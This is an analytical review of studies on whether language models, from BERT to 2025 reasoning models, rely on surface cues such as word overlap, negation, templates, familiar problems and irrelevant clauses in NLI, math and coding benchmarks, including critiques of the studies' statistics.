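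| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Lexical overlap exceptions, all types | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| – passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Subsequence exceptions | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Constituent exceptions | 3% | 24% | 13% |

On ordinary MNLI items, two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. But one run never recognised a swap, while another recognised two thirds of them. Testing only on MNLI would not have revealed this difference.

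The original HANS scores came from a single BERT model. Its 0% on swaps was at the bottom of the range across these runs, so BERT typically did better. But its 0% on passives was typical, because no run got above 4%. Even the best run was barely above chance on the lexical overlap exceptions as a whole.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that several different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a model reaches. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues showing that the runs that did relatively well on the overlap exceptions and those that failed occupy separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Two models with the same architecture, training data and benchmark score could therefore react quite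 differently to the same rewording of a prompt.

### Balancing a cue in an argument task

In the related Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model is given a claim and a reason and must choose the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded from early experiments that looking at words or phrases was not enough to solve the task.

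Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT-large on the task. Its best run reached 77% accuracy, only three points below the average for people without training. They suspected that the model was using cues in the warrants, especially the word "not". Exactly one of the two warrants contained "not" in 64% of the dataset, and in those cases that warrant was the right choice 61% of the time.

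Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, and its best run reached 71%. Adding the reasons raised this by four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. They add these gains together to reach 77%, and conclude that spurious cues explain BERT's entire performance. The sum is weak evidence, because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, and a model that sees only the warrants may work differently from one that sees everything. The word "not" cannot explain much by itself, because it predicted the right warrant on only 52% of the test items, though there were other cue words, such as "is", "do" and "are".

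Their second experiment is more convincing. They kept "not" but balanced it, along with every other cue in the warrants, by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became correct. In the example, the new claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each cue word then appears equally often in correct and incorrect warrants. On this balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run got 53%. Niven and Kao say they trained BERT on the original items, though they call the training set adversarial too in a caption.

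BERT could average 50% without guessing. A model that used only the warrants would choose the same one for an item and its negated copy, so it would always get exactly one of the two right. It could score well above 50% on the original items and equally far below 50% on the copies. This would be overstability, because the model's answer would stay the same when the claim was reversed.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their result shows that BERT did not use the claim in a way that still worked when the claim was negated. But the training set had only 1,210 items, and BERT failed to learn the task at all in five of the 20 ordinary runs, so the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from a better dataset.

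## Do large language models still follow word overlap, keywords and sentence templates?

BERT and its contemporaries learned NLI from large labelled datasets that contained surface cues. People now mostly describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model answers without further training. If the labelled data caused the reliance on surface cues, prompted models should rely on them less. Studies from 2021 to 2025 suggest that the best prompted models do rely less on word overlap, but that other cues still change their answers.

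### Learning from 48 examples

An early form of prompting still involved some fine-tuning. The researcher puts a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, and the model fills it with "yes" (entails), "maybe" (leaves open) or "no" (contradicts). Pretraining has already taught the model to fill in blanks, so it needs very few examples. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) asked whether training on so few examples would keep a model from picking up cues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label, 48 in all, and tested it on HANS.

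After training on MNLI examples, the model got 98.7% of the HANS pairs right when relying on word overlap gave the correct answer and 7.4% when it didn't. With SNLI examples, the figures were 91.3% and 31.7%. Shuffling the words within each sentence had little effect on the MNLI-trained model, which answered "entails" on 99.0% of the valid lexical overlap pairs before the shuffle and 92.3% after it.

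The model is very unlikely to have learned this from examples where the overlap rule works. Only 2,419 of MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs have complete overlap, so a random sample of 48 would usually include none. The model may have learned a weaker link between partial overlap and entailment, or pretraining may already have inclined it to treat similar sentences as agreeing. Either way, it had almost no chance to learn the exceptions from 48 examples.

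Kavumba and colleagues also split ordinary test sets into items with and without cues, by checking which ones a hypothesis-only classifier could solve. On SNLI, the prompted model scored 82.2% on items with cues and 67.1% on those without. On MNLI, it scored 69.5% and 38.6%. The MNLI split is hard to trust because their hypothesis-only classifier scored 90.1%, compared with about 55% for earlier ones. RoBERTa-large scores roughly 90% with the premise, so the items "without cues" may simply be the difficult ones.

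Kavumba and colleagues found less reliance on cues in COPA, where a model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. With 32 training examples, the model scored 77.7% on items whose answer choices contained cues and 76.8% on the rest. It did much worse on items without cues linking the question to the answer (53.5%, against 82.4% on items with them). But the researchers identified these linking cues by shuffling the words of the answers and seeing which items a model could still solve. Some of the cues are therefore ordinary knowledge about the world, since someone who reads "I tipped the bottle" can tell that "poured out" is the likelier effect even with the words in the wrong order.

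### Instructions for the wrong task

A model might also react to the form of an instruction without using its meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI. Some contained a sensible question, some contained an instruction for a different task, and some contained an unrelated sentence between the premise and the hypothesis, such as one about how long to boil bonito flakes. They tested models ranging from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion).

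When the models also had labelled examples to learn from, irrelevant templates worked about as well as sensible ones. GPT-3, with 16 examples in its prompt, had a median accuracy of 65% with sensible templates and 61% with irrelevant ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Without examples, most models were close to guessing. The best exception was T0++, which its developers had trained to follow instructions on many other tasks. Its accuracy varied widely within each kind of template:

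| What the template asked or added | Kind | T0++ accuracy on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Does this imply that…? | Sensible | 87% |
| Are we justified in saying that…? | Sensible | 77% |
| Is that grammatically correct? | Misleading | 78% |
| Is this a sports news? | Misleading | 53% |
| A complaint about inflections in English | Irrelevant | 72% |
| A remark about bonito flakes | Irrelevant | 48% |

All the sentences are grammatical, so T0++ would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar when asked to. It scored 78%, which is a clear case of overstability, because most of its answers stayed the same when the question changed. But three of the five irrelevant templates lowered its score to about 50%, so the instructions did have some effect.

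The same models were very sensitive to the choice of answer words. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for its absence. Models also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the meaning is nearly the same. T0 learned faster when the template asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when it asked a sensible question and the answers were "cat" and "dog".

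Webson and Pavlick doubt that reliance on cues in the examples explains all this. Their models did reasonably well on HANS in preliminary tests, and every template came with the same training examples, so those cues alone cannot explain why some templates worked better than others.

It is also unclear how a good reader should respond when the instruction is an irrelevant remark, such as one about bonito flakes. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave such items to people recruited online. When the instruction was a complaint about inflections, people gave the natural language inference (NLI) answer 79% of the time, and four models did so 67% to 83% of the time. Falling back on NLI when the instruction is useless is therefore weak evidence of shallow reading.

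Most of the models responded to misleading instructions differently from people. Webson and colleagues tested these instructions on sentence pairs for which the requested task and NLI had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, so they scored 0% when their answers were graded as NLI. GPT-3.5 scored 60% and T0++ scored 100%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 also scored 100% on that prompt, but across all the misleading prompts it came closest to the human pattern.

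### Hypotheses that are familiar as facts

A model may answer "entails" because the hypothesis matches a true statement from its pretraining data, regardless of the premise. McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They asked each model whether each hypothesis was true on its own, then compared how often it answered "entails" for hypotheses it had judged true and for those it had not.

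Valid inferences might happen to have more familiar conclusions, which could explain a difference between the two groups. To rule this out, McKenna and colleagues also replaced each premise with a random one. If the premise is "The ferry left at noon" and the hypothesis is "Paris is in France" (an invented example), "entails" is the wrong answer even though the hypothesis is true. The models still answered "entails" more often for hypotheses they labeled as true.

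*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this reliance on familiarity to the clues that let a classifier predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Both let a model answer without using the premise, but those clues come from the labelled dataset, while familiarity comes from pretraining, so balancing the words in an NLI dataset would not remove it. Familiarity is not strictly a surface cue, because nobody can identify it from the text without knowing what the model has seen. It could still produce prompt sensitivity in much the same way. For example, replacing a famous city with an obscure one in both sentences would leave the inference intact but make the hypothesis less familiar.

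### Cues in the prompt's examples

A few solved examples in a prompt can also contain spurious correlations. If every positive review among them happens to contain an asterisk, the model might label the next review by its wording or by whether it has an asterisk. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted simple cues, such as letters and signs, in prompts for classification and extraction tasks. They found that GPT-2 and OPT models tended to use these cues, larger models more than smaller ones.

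Size may have this effect partly because larger models are better at picking up any pattern in a prompt, including one the researcher planted. Following the asterisk also may not be an error when all the examples fit it, because the examples help define the task.

### Six shortcuts in one test

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, put the cue in the sentences to be judged instead. Their Shortcut Suite covers six shortcuts. Three are the HANS heuristics. The other three use edited MNLI pairs:

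- **Negation:** a phrase such as "and green is not red" follows the hypothesis.
- **Position:** a phrase such as "and red is red" appears five times, at varying places in the pair.
- **Style:** a program rewrites the premise in the English of the Bible.

They tested eight main models, and the table shows each model's accuracy in percent with a plain prompt and no examples. The HANS columns include only the pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Guessing evenly between "entails" and "does not entail" would score about 50% on those pairs, while guessing would score 33% in the other columns.

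| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
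| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

The original BERT run got 16% of the lexical overlap pairs right where entailment fails. In this test, GPT-4 got all such pairs right and 96.7% of the valid pairs, so word overlap doesn't explain its answers. Mistral-7B got 96.2% of the pairs without entailment right, but this is much weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on word overlap, because it was biased against answering "entails" and accepted only 53.9% of the valid pairs.

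The other two heuristics persisted longer. Gemini-Pro was right on 88.6% of the subsequence pairs where the heuristic gives the correct answer, but on 48.6% of those where it gives the wrong one. In one pair, the premise was that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro called the two sentences "syntactically identical" and answered "entails". LLaMA2-Chat-13B's results on these pairs were almost identical to BERT's, but it also answered "entails" too often on ordinary MNLI, so overlap may explain only part of its score.

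The phrases with "not" caused GPT-4's largest drop, 31 points. Some of that may come from the oddness of the text, since padding without negation lowered its score by 18 points. Some of the test's labels are also doubtful. Two of the six phrases, on history never changing and nothing coming from nothing, are not plainly true, so adding one to an entailed hypothesis might change the correct answer. But that affects at most a third of the entailed items, or about 11% of the set. Yuan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 answered "contradicts" more often with the phrases added, as expected if it relied on negation words. The effect was much smaller when they added such phrases to film reviews and asked for the sentiment, with GPT-4 falling only from 93.0% to 90.2%.

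### What the prompt settings changed

Yuan and colleagues ran every test with and without three solved examples, and with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), giving four settings. Adding three ordinary MNLI examples cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 83.8% to 38.7% on pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, and raised it from 69.5% to 93.3% on pairs where the heuristic holds. The examples mostly made the model more likely to answer "entails". When the examples came from the lexical overlap set instead, its accuracy on the pairs where the heuristic fails was 90.3%.

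They conclude that chain of thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. GPT-4's accuracy did rise from 80.0% to 94.0% on the failing constituent pairs, but it fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on the failing subsequence pairs. They also cite LLaMA2-Chat-13B's gain of 40.9 points on the failing constituent pairs. But its accuracy on the valid ones fell by 42 points, so it had stopped answering "entails" to nearly everything without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. With both examples and reasoning, GPT-4 scored 88.0% on the failing constituent pairs and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22.0%. Later studies give better evidence on step-by-step reasoning.

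Their conclusion that larger models use shortcuts more also holds in only some of the results. With solved examples in the prompt, the LLaMA2 models got steadily worse on failing pairs as model size increased, with accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs falling from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6%. Without examples, this trend disappeared, and the 70B model beat the 7B model on the failing pairs of all three heuristics, though by less than a percentage point on lexical overlap. In the newer LLaMA3 series, tested without examples, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on failing constituent pairs (11.1% against 40.1%) but better on lexical overlap.

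These models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model, so their scores are weak evidence of how often 2026 systems would fail on HANS. The 2026 car-wash study tested newer models and found that distance outweighed the decisive fact in most of them, but distance is a different cue from shared words.

### Tying a sentence pattern to a subject

The cue can also be grammatical. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If geography questions in the training data usually follow one pattern, a model might learn to give a geographical answer whenever it sees that pattern. In their example, a model may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because it has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

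To test this, they planted the correlation themselves. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia facts, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation: country, genre, employer's headquarters and so on. Each of these relations, which they call domains, got one template of its own. The wording was deliberately neutral, so that no word gave the relation away. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, on 21,606 such sentences, and tested whether it could supply the second name. The test used five versions of each template. For countries they were:

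| Version | Text before the missing name | Same parts of speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | Yes |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | Yes |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | Yes |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | Yes |
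| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | No |

In the in-domain tests, each pair of names appeared in its own relation's template. In the cross-domain tests, it appeared in another's, so that a country pair might be in the genre template. The expected answer was the same in both. These are the shares of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models:

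| Model | Test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | In-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | Cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | In-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | In-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | Cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

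Shaib and colleagues interpret this as both kinds of error. Moving the 7B model's pairs to another domain's template cut its accuracy from 0.92 to 0.51, although the new sentence meant nearly the same thing. When the key words were replaced with antonyms, accuracy was still 0.90. The effect persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning, and base models gave similar results.

The models may have memorised the pairs and answered "France" to any sentence containing "Paris". This may explain much of the 0.51 accuracy that remained, but it cannot explain the fall of 0.41, because both tests used the same pairs.

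The cross-domain prompts were underspecified, which may explain part of the drop and is another reason for caution about what the models learned. Because the wording was neutral, only the template indicated which relation to complete. Given Catalonia in the template for "instance of", the 7B model answered "province", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was Spain. But "province" is a sensible answer if the template means what it meant in training.

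The antonym result is also weaker than it looks, at least for countries, because "lacking a detachment" means nearly the same as "having an association". If parts of speech alone had triggered the answer, the disfluent sentences should have triggered it too, but the 7B model's accuracy on them was only 0.22. The model probably learned a cue that combined the part-of-speech pattern with some of the ordinary words that the exact, synonym and antonym versions share.

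### Looking for the same effect in finished models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using FlanV2, a training collection that puts many datasets into fixed prompt templates. They had no practical way to count which templates each model had seen with which inputs, so they called a template in-domain for an input if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and cross-domain if it did not.

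On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by mood, replacing words in the template with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first three drops look like those in the planted experiment, but the method would produce drops anyway. A model that has failed with one wording will tend to fail with a close synonym, whether the cause is the grammar, a confusing template or a hard tweet. The antonym and disfluent versions are more informative, because a model that relied on the template should still do well on them in-domain. OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models known to have trained on this data, scored 0.46 on the antonym version and 0.15 on the disfluent version. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, these scores look more like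 reliance on particular words than on sentence patterns.

Individual answers do show overstability. When GPT-4o-mini was asked how the attitude of a cheerful message would *not* be labelled, it replied that the attitude would likely be labelled positive, which answers the more usual question of how it would be labelled.

Llama-4-Maverick's results on another NLI dataset, e-SNLI, were nearly the same in both groups (0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms, 0.53 in both with antonyms). Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the items. But a model that could do the task under most wordings would also give similar results in both groups, and the lower score with antonyms is some evidence against pure memorisation. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning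 models.

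## What happens when a familiar problem is reworded or altered?

A model can also link a whole problem to a method for solving it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, describe two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). A model could get this answer by working out how fast the gap closes, or it could recognise a familiar kind of problem and divide the distance by the sum of the speeds.

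Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities with two kinds of edit. The first changes surface details but not the method, for example by replacing the cars with trains and 300 km with 450. Someone who understands the problem should do equally well on both versions, so a drop in accuracy suggests oversensitivity. The second leaves the wording nearly the same but changes the method needed. If the cars drive away from each other, they never meet, and a model that still answers "2.3 hours" shows overstability. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes both models whose performance looks adequate but varies with minor changes and models that stick to learned patterns when the context shifts.

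The models in the studies below all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often 2026 models would fail.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and conditions that kept the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them, with eight worked examples in the prompt and a request for step-by-step reasoning. In a variant called NoOp, they also added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the results, in percent:

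| Model | Original 100 questions | New versions (average) | Irrelevant clause added (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Each model's score varied across the 50 versions of the 100 questions, and Phi-3.5-mini's best score was about 15 percentage points above its worst. Most of the models always chose the most likely next word, so the names and numbers, rather than random sampling, must have affected whether they got a question right. But a spread of this size is unsurprising, because a model with an 82% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would typically have a gap of about 17 points between its best and worst scores over 50 versions.

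When only the names changed, the models' typical scores stayed close to their scores on the original questions. Changing the numbers had a larger effect. Changing names is the purer test of reliance on surface cues, because new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

### Did the scores really fall?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the models' training data, which would inflate the original scores. They also hypothesise that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically. Both explanations are needed only if scores really drop when the questions are altered.

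Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. But a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. They report a similar objection by Ivanova and colleagues (2025), who proposed a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh's group concedes that the results are not statistically significant under that test, but doesn't accept its assumptions.

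Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models, all with under 30 billion parameters. They used a model of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u

The variant term is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u gives each of the 100 questions its own difficulty. A negative b means the new versions are harder for the model. The estimate of b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models, even before correcting for multiple tests.

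The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range had not increased significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because a test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a fall of a few points. But chance could also explain why nearly all the models fell, since they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the new versions. Some of the published scores also look unreliable. For five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the averages and standard deviations on the new versions are identical, so some of these figures are probably copies. The largest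 drop, Gemma-7B's fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, depends on one of these figures.

Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when the examples used different wording, but not when it wrote Python code and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests weak arithmetic. The only explanation they found for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B was that the models were reproducing learned patterns, though they could not rule out sensitivity to the prompt's format. Tests with new names and numbers therefore provide evidence for surface heuristics in only about two models in 20.

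### Adding an irrelevant clause

The drops on NoOp are much too large for these statistical objections to explain. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Question length cannot be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because GPT-4o and o1-preview did much better when the added clauses were relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested clauses that added a step to the problem, such as a further change in the price of a phone call. GPT-4o scored 93.9% with one such clause and 88.0% with two, but 63.1% with an irrelevant clause that it should have ignored. For o1-preview, the figures were 95.4%, 94.0% and 77.4%.

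Models' errors on altered problems are consistent with a heuristic that turns certain words into operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often treated "discount" as a signal to multiply, whatever the context. If word problems in the training data rarely contain unused information, a rule of using every number would also work well on those problems, but it would fail when an irrelevant number is added.

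However, people expect the details in a question to matter, and some of the added clauses could reasonably change how someone reads it. Errors on the kiwi item are hard to defend this way, since small kiwis still count toward the total. Another item asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview both answered $39, the difference in cost between the loaves and muffins left after the donation. "If" normally introduces a condition that affects the answer, so a careful person might also answer $39.

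A third item falls in between. It lists what school supplies cost now and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview gave last year's total of $261.90. This is a clearer mistake because the question includes "now" several times, although "assuming" suggests that the solver should use the 10%.

Examples could show a model that it should ignore such clauses. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved NoOp questions in the prompt, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. So misunderstanding what the questioner wanted probably doesn't fully explain these two small models' errors. They also tried eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, which showed the right calculation but not what to do with the extra clause. This didn't help the models in their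 main comparison either, though it helped some weaker ones considerably.

### Edits that call for a different method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, used the second kind of edit, along with the first as a control. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. For each, annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple edit that kept the solution method and a hard edit that made it fail. Both edits changed as little text as possible, and both changed the correct answer. These are the results for some of the 18 models, in percent:

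| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits made little difference to the best models, so those models had not just memorised the published answers. The hard edits lowered every model's score, but they were meant to require more difficult mathematics, so even a model that did not rely on surface heuristics would do worse on them. For example, annotators raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number so large that there were too many cases to try. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these edits make the problems more complex.

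Contamination can also lead to lower accuracy on altered problems. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% of those from its test set. After the simple edits, it solved 7.3% of the training-set problems. Its original score seems to have depended on having seen those problems, and the lower score is a better measure of what it could do. With NoOp, the added text might have distracted the models. Contamination, difficulty and distraction can all lower accuracy, so a drop alone doesn't show that a model used a surface heuristic.

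A model's specific wrong answer is more informative than the fact that it failed. If the model fails because the altered problem is too hard, there is no particular reason for its answer to match the original problem's. If it applies the old method without accounting for the edit, its answer often will match. Huang and colleagues give an example in which ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The original problem is to find the probability that the three are sitting together, which is 1/12. The edited version also requires each presenter to be sitting beside the one who presents next, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

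Only a minority of the errors exactly matched the original problem's answer. On the hard edits, o1-mini gave that answer in 9 of its 60 errors, GPT-4o in 14 of 169, and Llama-3.1-8B in 18 of 251. These counts exclude cases where a model applied the old method to new numbers and got a different wrong answer. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

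If the 40% held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, about 24 of them would come from memorisation, which is roughly half the 46-problem gap between its scores on the simple and hard edits. This estimate is very rough, since with a sample of 20 the true share could easily be between 20% and 60%. Still, it suggests that both memorisation and difficulty mattered.

The errors were also intermittent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the round-table problem right in 10 of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its failures were the kind described above. This suggests that the model could follow several methods from the same prompt, including the familiar one.

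Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 57 hard-edit problems that it had previously missed, but failed on 27 that it had solved. For o1-mini, both numbers were 24, so its accuracy didn't change. The example may have provided useful mathematics while making the models more likely to reuse the original method. But some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model that solves a problem in half its attempts will often switch from right to wrong between two runs.

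### Easy problems with one condition changed

Yan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of difficulty by using elementary questions. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, includes 158 pairs of Chinese text problems, mostly taken from collections of brain teasers and children's puzzles. In each pair, a small change to the wording calls for a completely different solution, as when the two cars drive away from each other. The car-wash question has a similar trap, since it looks like an ordinary question about a short trip. GPT-4o judged the answers, and more than 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 took part. The last column gives the results when the prompt added that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should take it literally:

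| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini-high | 85.9 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 |

The altered car problem is no harder than the original, because it needs no calculation. But 32 of the altered problems have no solution, and recognising this may be a separate difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 got 3% of these 32 right and o1 got 14%. Without them, the two models' scores on the altered problems would rise only to about 28% and 34%, so most of the drop would remain.

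Part of the drop comes from how Yan and colleagues chose the problems. They picked originals that leading models could already solve, which guarantees high scores on those, but they did not apply the same filter to the altered versions. The comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of the edit, though it's hard to see how this could account for a gap of more than 50 points on questions this simple.

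A model might also notice the change and assume that it's a typing error. The added instruction tests this. With it, o1 recovered 11 of the points it had lost, but on average models still scored about 47 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, compared with 52 without the instruction. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the instruction often became too strict, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the question had not defined "fair".

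Prompting could help more on the unsolvable problems. GPT-4.5 got 13% of these right with the plain prompt and 58% when the prompt included both the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem with its answer. It could apparently recognise many of them once the prompt suggested they might appear. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11% with the same additions.

Translation can add ambiguity. Yan and colleagues report that o1 also failed an English version of the car problem, in which the cars "travel in the opposite directions". That wording can also describe two cars approaching each other, so the familiar answer is reasonable in English. The Chinese phrase, which means roughly "back to back", doesn't allow that reading.

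### Running the old tests on new code

In programming, researchers can check automatically whether a wrong answer to an altered problem would have been right for the original. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 exercises from LeetCode, a site where each problem comes with a set of tests. They swapped a key word in each, such as "max" for "min", asked six models to write the program, and ran the original tests on the results. A program that follows the edited prompt should usually fail these tests, so one that passes has almost certainly solved the original problem instead.

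Each exercise went through up to ten successive swaps. When the prompt kept the exercise's original function name, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. Added difficulty can't explain this result, because a model that found the new task too hard would write faulty code, which would rarely pass tests for a different task.

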